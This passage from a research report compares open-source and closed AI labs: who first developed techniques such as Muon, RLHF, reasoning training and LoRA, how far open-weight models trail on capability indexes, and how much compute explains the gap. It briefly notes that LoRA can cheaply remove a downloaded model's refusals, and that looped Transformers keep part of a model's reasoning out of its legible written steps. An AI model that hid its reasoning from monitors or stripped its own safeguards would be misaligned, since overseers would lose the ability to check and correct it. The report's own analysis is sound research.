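The contest made this better evidence than most papers offer. Researchers often compare a new rule with a badly tuned version of the old one, but in the contest anyone who could tune AdamW well enough would have taken the record back. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) shows how much tuning can matter, using a later modification of Muon that varies how strongly training shrinks the weights. In the smallest models, about 90% of the reported gain disappeared once ordinary Muon was tuned with equal care. The surviving share grew with model size, from 10% to 21%,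 but the largest model had only 15 million active weights.

Jordan did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion weights. Moonshot found that it did, after its researchers added weight decay to control some weights that grew too large in long runs. Moonshot used this version to train Kimi K2 in 2025. GLM-4.5, another large Chinese open-weight model, was also trained with Muon. DeepSeek adopted it in 2026, and so did Microsoft for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights. PyTorch, the most widely used software library for training neural networks, now includes Muon with a choice between Jordan's and Moonshot's settings.

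Academics contributed before and after Jordan. In 2015 and 2022, other researchers had proposed equalising the strengths, but their methods were slower and their results weren't convincing. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had recommended the fast polynomial approach in a paper they sent to Jordan. In the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*, the mathematicians describe how they later worked out the best polynomial for each round. With this and many other improvements, the contest record has fallen to 1.23 minutes.

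Jordan now works at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation. When a closed lab hires an inventor, it gains their know-how and no citation records it, so documented adoption probably understates what closed labs take from open work. The hire does not prove that OpenAI trains its models with Muon.

### Human feedback and reasoning models

Closed labs were first with two of the most important changes in how language models behave. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, using people's choices between short video clips to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. OpenAI then applied the approach to GPT-3. It made the resulting InstructGPT models the default in its API in January 2022, after more than a year of testing with customers, and published the paper that March.

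Open Assistant, one of the volunteer projects on Sernau's list, followed in April 2023, 13 months after OpenAI's paper and well over two years after the first customers tried the models. OpenAI could pay people to write and rank answers, while Open Assistant had to recruit thousands of volunteers.

The other change was the reasoning model. OpenAI followed o1-preview with the full o1 in December 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. But it withheld the algorithm and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

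DeepSeek's paper of January 2025 supplied a recipe that others could follow. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the developers gave a base model problems in mathematics and programming. The model wrote several solutions to each, and a program checked the answers. GRPO then scored each solution relative to the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is the reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one solution out of four is correct, it scores about +1.7 and the other three about −0.6 each. Training makes the words of the successful solution more likely and those of the others less likely. R1-Zero saw no human examples of reasoning, yet its accuracy on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples at the start and more training at the end.

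OpenAI had a working product first, but several of the ingredients were already public. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. *NN Inner Monologue* notes that training models on step-by-step solutions had become standard by 2023. The habit of writing out steps goes back to the AI Dungeon players. OpenAI seems to have been the first to find that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, at sufficient scale, produces a much stronger model.

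Launching o1 also helped OpenAI's competitors, because it showed them that the approach worked. Alibaba released the weights of a smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, though without a full recipe. By that measure, the open side was less than three months behind in having a reasoning model. OpenAI has since confirmed the general approach in its gpt-oss model card, which describes training with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for o3, a successor to o1. The card does not give enough detail for anyone to repeat the training.

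### LoRA and the difference between inventing and spreading

Microsoft researchers, not volunteers, invented LoRA, the cheap fine-tuning method behind much of the activity in Sernau's memo. They published it with code in June 2021. They wanted a practical way to customise very large models, and they tested LoRA on GPT-3, whose weights were available to Microsoft but not to hobbyists.

For more than a year after Microsoft's paper, mostly specialists used LoRA. In late 2022 hobbyists adapted it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, so that people could train the model on a face or a drawing style using a home computer. Eric Wang's LoRA version of Alpaca followed in March 2023, 21 months after the paper. When kaiokendev's method for longer contexts appeared that June, other hobbyists used LoRA to fine-tune models for it.

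Microsoft invented LoRA, so advocates are wrong to cite it as proof that open communities invent techniques first. Volunteers did make it ubiquitous, which was a large contribution because a method that hardly anyone uses has little effect, good or bad. Its spread also matters for safety, because LoRA lets people change a downloaded model's behaviour, including its refusals, with little computing power.

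### Agent programs

Agent programs, which let a model carry out a series of actions, are harder to date because people disagree about what counts as one. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. After the user typed in a goal, the program prompted GPT-4 for a plan and a next step, carried out that step (a web search, for example), and sent back the result with a prompt for another. This continued until GPT-4's output indicated that the goal was met or the user stopped the program.

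Related work by companies and university researchers came before AutoGPT, which volunteers built. In December 2021, OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to search and read web pages. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and actions. A week before AutoGPT came out, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT call outside services. AutoGPT was nearly two years ahead of OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf and appeared in January 2025.

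AutoGPT was new in that it let the loop run largely unattended towards almost any goal, and anybody with an API key could use it. It was also unreliable and often repeated steps without making progress. Operator ran on a model that OpenAI had trained specifically to use a browser. Richards was early with the idea of a general-purpose agent, but OpenAI had done the harder work of making a model better at the job.

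OpenClaw is a weaker example of open groups coming first, because it put existing abilities together in a form that many people found more useful. The programmer Peter Steinberger released the original version under another name in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can keep working between messages. Anthropic's Claude Code had been editing files and running commands since February 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had combined browsing with other tools that July. In this case too, a closed lab hired the inventor when Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026.

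Both programs also relied heavily on closed models. As with step-by-step prompting, people outside the labs could experiment because the labs sold access.

### What the first experiments needed

The cases differ a good deal in what somebody needed in order to try the idea:

| Technique | First public appearance | Who | What the early experiments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | July 2020 | Players and API users | Access to GPT-3 |
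| AutoGPT's loop | March 2023 | Richards | Paid calls to GPT-4 |
| Dividing positions | June 2023 | kaiokendev | LLaMA's weights and a short fine-tuning run |
| Changing the base | June 2023 | bloc97 | LLaMA's weights and no training |
| Muon | October 2024 | Jordan and collaborators | Eight H100s for less than an hour per run |
| LoRA | June 2021 | Microsoft | GPT-3's weights, for the largest tests |
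| InstructGPT's training | January 2022 | OpenAI | GPT-3's weights and paid human raters |
| Large-scale reasoning training | September 2024 | OpenAI | A leading base model and long training runs |

Outsiders found techniques first when trying an idea cost little money and they could see the result quickly. At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, a 45-minute run on eight chips in the nanoGPT contest costs $18, so a participant could try dozens of ideas for the price of a laptop. The players could see within seconds whether GPT-3 had got a sum right. OpenAI's two inventions required a very capable model to start from and a lot of human labour or computing.

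Companies can beat outsiders to a technique even when it takes little computing power to develop, because they employ many good researchers, who can run small experiments as well as large ones. Microsoft's researchers also tested LoRA on small public models, so a university or a hobbyist could have invented it. Google needed only eight chips to train the Transformer.

The cost of an experiment also depends on what others have already released. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000, while the final training run for the base model had cost about $5.6 million. Anyone who starts from published weights avoids the larger cost. The context-extension work, done on a hobbyist's budget, also depended on released weights, since bloc97's three lines of code would have been useless without LLaMA. Releasing weights therefore spreads a finished model and increases the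 number of people who can afford to look for the next improvement, whether harmless or dangerous.

If this pattern holds, governments should expect surprises from outside the labs mainly in prompting, agent software, ways of running models and small-scale training. Techniques that need very large training runs are more likely to appear first at a few companies. Muon fits partly in both groups, because volunteers could invent it with little compute, but it took Moonshot's resources to show that it worked at full size. A regulator that followed only closed labs would have missed Muon until large companies began to use it.

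### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These cases can't be used to estimate how often volunteers come first, because they were chosen for being famous, well documented or popular with one side of the argument. Anyone looking for volunteer inventions will find YaRN and Muon, whether volunteers produce 40% of important techniques or 1%.

Histories of who had a technique first rarely include failures. Michael Crawshaw, a researcher quoted by the Simons Foundation, describes the many attempts to replace Adam, AdamW's predecessor, as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Academics, companies and hobbyists have all contributed failed attempts. A fair comparison of the groups' productivity would have to count these, along with the people and money behind them.

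Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. In September 2026, press reports revealed that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used looped Transformers, which pass information repeatedly through the same block of layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, explains that this reduces computation but leaves part of the model's reasoning out of its written steps. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and promised more details later.

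OpenAI did not necessarily invent the design, since published studies had already measured its savings. But without a leak, outsiders might not have known that a leading closed model used it. An invention that OpenAI kept secret would be even harder to find. The known cases must therefore leave out some techniques that closed labs had first, and nobody outside the labs can say how many.

The total also depends on where one technique ends and the next begins. The work on longer contexts could count as one volunteer invention, or as five if dividing positions, changing the base, adjusting s as the text grows, treating hands differently and YaRN each get an entry. A single entry for OpenAI's reasoning models may cover dozens of unpublished techniques.

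To estimate how often open-source communities have techniques first, researchers would have to choose the techniques before looking up who invented them, as the inventories try to do. They would also need to know when closed labs first used each technique privately, and those dates are in internal records.

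## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Outsiders rarely know when a closed lab first used a technique, but they can test the models it has released. Several groups have used test scores to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. These estimates track when models reached a given level of capability, not when anyone invented the techniques behind it. A company can invent a useful technique and still have the weaker model because it trained with less compute, or match a rival's score without having invented anything.

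### Looking back and looking forward

The usual measure is the backward-looking lag. For an open-weight model released on date D, it is

lag = D − T,

where T is the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), measures how far 23 open-weight models trailed closed ones. Each was the best open-weight model when it came out. The scores come from the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests and is produced by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For example, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, had already reached that level, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months. The best closed model by the time GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, which was 9 points higher.

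The lag doesn't depend on how good the closed leader is. If Fable 5 had scored 80, GLM-5.2 would still have been 3.4 months behind. The forward-looking lag, which is the time from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it, does depend on the leader. It is more useful to anyone preparing for a new capability to spread, but nobody can measure it until the matching open-weight model is released.

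Backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ a lot. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026. Extending the trend in Chinese models' scores gave a forward-looking lag of about 11 months behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released that April.

In hacking, at least, an open-weight model seems to have caught up sooner. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer Kimi model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated computer networks. AISI treats Mythos 5 as representing the closed frontier of June 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, seven months after Mythos Preview.

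Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a service in October, some weeks before people could download the weights, so the lag is shorter when counted from the launch. The download date matters more for misuse, because a company can monitor and ban users while the model runs only on its own service.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Epoch AI bases its estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which borrows from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who have answered different exam questions. The index gives each model a capability c. It gives each benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, a difficulty d and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

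1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))).

If c equals d, the expected score is 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 160 should score 73% and a model at 140 should score 27%. With a slope of 0.3, the scores would be 95% and 5%. A steep benchmark therefore separates models close to its difficulty well, but much weaker models all score near zero and much stronger ones all score near 100%.

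Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the expected scores match the actual scores as closely as possible. This puts every benchmark on the same scale, so Epoch can compare models that were tested on few of the same benchmarks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this scale.

The main weakness is that each model gets only one number. A model that is excellent at coding but poor at abstract reasoning gets a middling score that describes neither ability. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that averages can hide a dramatic difference on a single test, and recommended "no averaging" when presenting results for Ai2's Olmo models.

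The estimated lag can also vary about threefold depending on the index. Kimi K3 trails by 4.4 to 5.3 months based on a preliminary ECI score, but by about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01. Agentic tasks and short coding problems, which developers of open-weight models have worked hard on, make up 58% of that index. ECI relies less on hand-chosen weightings, so it is the better guide to general capability, though perhaps not to usefulness for everyday coding.

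### Epoch's estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 points, since January 2023. The gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

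The May 2026 estimate of 4 months, or 8 points, used a new calculation. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. Because the method changed and the earlier estimate was so uncertain, the rise from 3 months to 4 is weak evidence that the gap widened.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, with a range of 151 to 161. These ranges overlap enough that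 Epoch's rule can count the two models as level, although Kimi's best estimate is lower.

When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from 4 months to 6. The 8-point score gap also suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 8 points is nearly 7 months of progress. Six months is probably a better summary of Epoch's data than the four months in its headline.

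Even that may understate the lag, because closed labs don't always release their best models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The lag behind released models is still the relevant measure for a government worried about what the public can download, but unreleased models also count when judging who is ahead in research.

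The best closed models have kept improving quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability.

Epoch estimates a longer lag for particular skills than for general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about 7 months on a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a special version of the index to compare closed models with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks in October 2026. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

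These figures are for the best open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming card. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on one such card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of Epoch's page. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks.

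### Public and private tests

Open-weight models trail closed ones by longer on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept mostly secret, than on public ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually every 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. This produced about 110 usable measurements.

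Tuning to familiar tests is the most likely explanation. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, and sometimes the benchmark's questions end up in the training data. Both raise the score more than they improve the model's general ability. Closed labs can do this too, but they have more paying customers to learn from and may care less about benchmark scores.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Going by DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks, the model was about as capable as closed models released 2 months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about 8 months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to make the model look bad. Its results show where the difference lies:

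| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest problems (OTIS-AIME, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

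Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. DeepSeek hadn't reported results on that benchmark and may have made less effort to do well on it. The mathematics and science tests have also become too easy to distinguish between the best models. When they all score above 90%, a large difference in ability may change the score by only a few points.

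CAISI combined its results using a simpler version of the method behind ECI, in which every task has the same slope. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time, which is a larger gap than the 8-month lag may suggest.

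Company announcements are even more selective than public benchmarks. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none covered hacking, very long texts or advanced mathematics. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

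Some of the difference between public and private benchmarks may come from how analysts measure the lag. An open-weight model that scores 49.9% hasn't crossed a 50% threshold, and the measured lag may grow by months before the next release crosses it. The lag also looks too long if nobody tested the first open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold, and too short if the untested model is a closed one. In the 17-benchmark comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 judged which measurements to exclude because of such gaps in testing, and the analysts sometimes overruled it.

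Private tests have their own problems. Their owners often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the developers from seeing the questions, but a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's weights on cloud machines and checking that it could reproduce one of the company's published scores. Closed labs have also had more access to some private tests. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have raised its models' scores and made the lag look longer.

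So the lag on unfamiliar work is probably closer to 8 to 10 months than to 4 to 6, though 8 to 10 may be somewhat too long. The shorter estimate is a better guide to popular skills such as coding, which developers of open-weight models train for directly. Which estimate better fits a dangerous skill depends on whether developers have been training for it, perhaps without intending harm.

### Several estimates for one model

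At least three groups have compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, and their estimates of how far it trails differ. The months in CAISI's rows come from the models' release dates.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, according to Z.ai | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (April and May 2026) | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
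| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Cyber, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| General capability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Z.ai's claim is the hardest to accept. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a coding test that Z.ai could not have trained on. CAISI still judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release.

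The two AISI rows suggest that open-weight models trail further on long tasks than on short ones. Each short task tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, while the simulated networks require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks, but on the main network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not a leader in hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its figures may slightly exaggerate the lag.

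Kimi K3 appeared a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it and placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. They did not give the lag in months. Cyber results also don't measure the lag in other dangerous fields, such as biology, which would need separate tests.

### How long GPT-3 took to reproduce

In a 2022 study, before indexes like these existed, Ben Cottier examined the models that other groups had built to rival GPT-3 and when each group managed it. He did the study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities and later led the inventory of techniques in the ten largest documented models.

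OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind finished training a comparable model, Gopher, about seven months later, but did not reveal it until December 2021. Meta's OPT-175B followed in May 2022, almost two years after GPT-3. It was one of the first models of that size whose weights outside researchers could get, though they had to apply for them.

A history like this can include training dates and private models, which test scores alone would miss. It shows that much of the wait for open weights came from DeepMind's decision not to release a model it already had. It also shows that other closed labs trail the leader, so openness isn't the only reason for a lag. But a reproduction study depends on someone's judgment of which models are comparable, and it covers only one capability level. Comparing the two-year lag for GPT-3 with Epoch's figure of three or four months therefore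 doesn't prove that the gap has shrunk.

### Whether the gap moves in cycles

Recent estimates disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found a drop from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months in 2026. AISI's cyber estimate fell from 6–10 months for models of early and mid-2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and AISI says it has broadly held since then. But in the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag has grown since January 2025. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, also read CAISI's results as a widening gap, although CAISI compares China with the United States, not open with closed models. Three months earlier, Lambert had described a gap of about six months as "holding steady".

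Much of this disagreement may come from where each comparison starts. The gap on yaroslavvb's graph was widest at DeepSeek-V3, so any later model was likely to make the gap look like it was shrinking. The 17-benchmark comparison found the smallest lag around the time DeepSeek released R1, only a month after V3, so later models were likely to make the gap look like it was growing.

The three eras that Cloutier and colleagues describe, each started by a closed lab's advance that others then copied, would explain such swings. The team chose different benchmarks for each era and timed how long open-weight models took to match an early closed leader:

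| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek R1, updated version (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |

They conclude that the time halves with each era. (The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI began to offer GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API.)

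These forward-looking lags measure how long open-weight models take to match the model in the second column, even if better closed models have come out by then. For example, OpenAI had already released o3 by the time DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview. Open-weight models may therefore match an earlier closed model and still be as far behind the current leader as before.

Three eras are also too few to establish a halving of the lag. The result depends on which model starts each era, and the team could choose those models with hindsight. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 outperformed Opus 4.5 on the agent-era benchmarks, and open-weight models took 6 months to pass it. If the agent era started with GPT-5.2, the lag would fall from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of about 30% rather than half. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The original R1 had matched o1-preview on several of them after only 4.3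 months, about half the time the team gives.

The claim that the gap opens and closes has better support than the claim that it closes twice as fast each time. Epoch's index, which uses different tests and a different method, also shows open-weight models catching up in mid-2024 and falling behind again when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. DeepSeek's V3 was nearly ten months behind in December 2024, but R1, which DeepSeek made by adding reasoning training to V3's base model, was much closer to the frontier a month later. Reasoning training seems to explain most of the improvement, though nobody has measured both models' lags in the same way.

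No comparable jump has opened a lasting gap in 2026, at least on the Artificial Analysis index. At the start of December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, also open-weight, 177 days behind. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 above Fable 5, which was only five weeks older. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because benchmarks are an imperfect measure of how well a model does that work.

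If the gap does move in cycles, the average lag is a poor forecast of how much warning governments will get. They would have the most time after a closed lab introduces a new method that others don't yet understand, and much less when a closed lab improves on a method that open-weight companies already use.

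## Compute, private know-how and copying as explanations of the gap

Closed labs could be ahead because they know techniques that others don't, or because they have more compute. The reason affects how long a lead can last. Know-how can spread through one published paper or one departing employee, while a group without enough chips would trail even if it knew every technique. Compute probably explains the largest part of the gap. Private know-how is harder to measure, partly because the labs hide it. Open-weight companies have made up some of the difference by copying.

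### Separating compute from know-how

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted one equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

- y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 2 at 88%.
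- β₀ is a constant.
- c is training compute, estimated as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens of training data. β is the gain from a tenfold increase.
- δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in. It measures shared progress, meaning whatever improved everybody's models at a given level of compute.
- ν depends only on the developer. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
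- ε is whatever remains, and is particular to one model.

The estimate for β is 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. The period effect for late 2024 and early 2025 is 0.69, equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Developers could therefore reach a given score with less than a seventh of the compute they needed in early 2023.

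Developers differed by more than that. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and the most efficient company got 61 times as much. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

At the frontier, growth in compute swamped all of this. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%. The best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% with about 5,000 times the compute. Mertens and colleagues split the improvement as follows, with small differences due to rounding:

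| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's know-how | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger gain than GPT-4.5 achieved, which means the model was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. Overall, the researchers attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

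Know-how mattered more in small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, and shared progress and developers' know-how contributed about equally to the drop. Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that score with the least compute. Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and training the result to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, is consistent with that training step alone. Some of the apparent efficiency therefore arises because the equation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

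The study relies mainly on one benchmark, though a second analysis using hard mathematics problems gave similar results, with a shared gain of 11 times rather than 7.5. It also excludes reasoning models, because the researchers had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. Reasoning models are the advance for which a closed lab's private technique seems to have mattered most.

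The developer effect is a poor measure of technique. It includes anything a company does consistently, such as collecting better data, training on a stronger model's answers, or preparing its models for the kind of question in MMLU-Pro. It also places Nvidia and Microsoft far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which is an implausible ranking of their techniques.

The compute figures for closed models are outsiders' guesses, mostly from one website. The study's best estimate is that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error is so large that the true figure could be anywhere from a fifth of their efficiency to more than 500 times it. The estimate for Anthropic is about as uncertain. The study therefore gives good evidence that some developers have know-how that others lack, but it doesn't show whether the leading closed labs are among them.

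To test whether the guesses mattered, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best late model, and compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5 in log-odds against 0.7 for shared progress. But they put V3's training at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. Their formula apparently counted all of V3's 671 billion weights, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. With Epoch's figure, compute's contribution drops to about 0.5, less than that of shared progress, and DeepSeek must be more efficient than the study suggests. The 80–90% figure therefore depends heavily on a guess about GPT-4.5. A safer conclusion is that compute was the largest single factor at the frontier, rather than nearly the only one.

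### Techniques that pay off at scale

The equation also assumes that a technique multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues, whose team also includes Neil Thompson, found that this assumption is wrong for the techniques that matter most. They defined a technique's gain, f(C), so that training with the technique on C/f(C) units of compute gives the same result as training without it on C units. For most of the techniques they tested, f(C) was small and roughly constant.

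For the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, f(C) grew with C because the avoidable part of a model's error falls as a power of compute, C^(−α), and α was larger for the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, gives an advantage of about 350-fold for an early version of the Transformer.

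Adding the other techniques brings the total gain to 3,360-fold at that budget, but only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Under Moore's law, hardware would have improved about 32-fold in a decade, so at very small scales better chips helped more than better techniques. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets.

That conclusion is only partly discouraging for small groups. An H100 can do 10¹⁶ operations in ten seconds, which is far too little compute to train a useful language model. Eight H100s running for a month at 40% of their rated speed provide about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a university team with one such machine can now get most of the 2023 gain. The team cannot benefit from techniques that help only at the amounts of compute used for today's largest models.

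The two techniques behind most of the gain, the Transformer and Chinchilla's balance of training data and model size, have been public for years. If a closed lab gets more out of them than a university does, that is because it has more compute, not better information. Larger compute budgets may also explain some of what looks like invention. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models with the same mixture-of-experts design but growing compute budgets. The models' efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers because the design never changes.

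These findings rely on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, and the study covers techniques only up to 2023. Still, they suggest that the gap can't be divided exactly between compute and technique, because the value of a technique depends on how much compute it is used with.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. Gaps this large exist. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, combined. A smaller company could invent better techniques, replicate the leaders' techniques, or distill their models. These methods close the gap only if they help the smaller company more than the larger one.

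A shortage of compute can encourage invention. A lab with a huge training run loses a lot if an unusual design fails, so it may stick to what it knows, while DeepSeek had good reason to try something like MLA. But labs spend most of their research compute on experiments, and richer labs can run more of them. Richer labs also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, still about a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho therefore expects the richer labs to invent faster, if anything, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

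Those are famous successes chosen with hindsight. Ho grants that some of them may not have needed much compute, and the Transformer certainly didn't. Rich companies may produce more inventions mainly because inventive people go to work for them.

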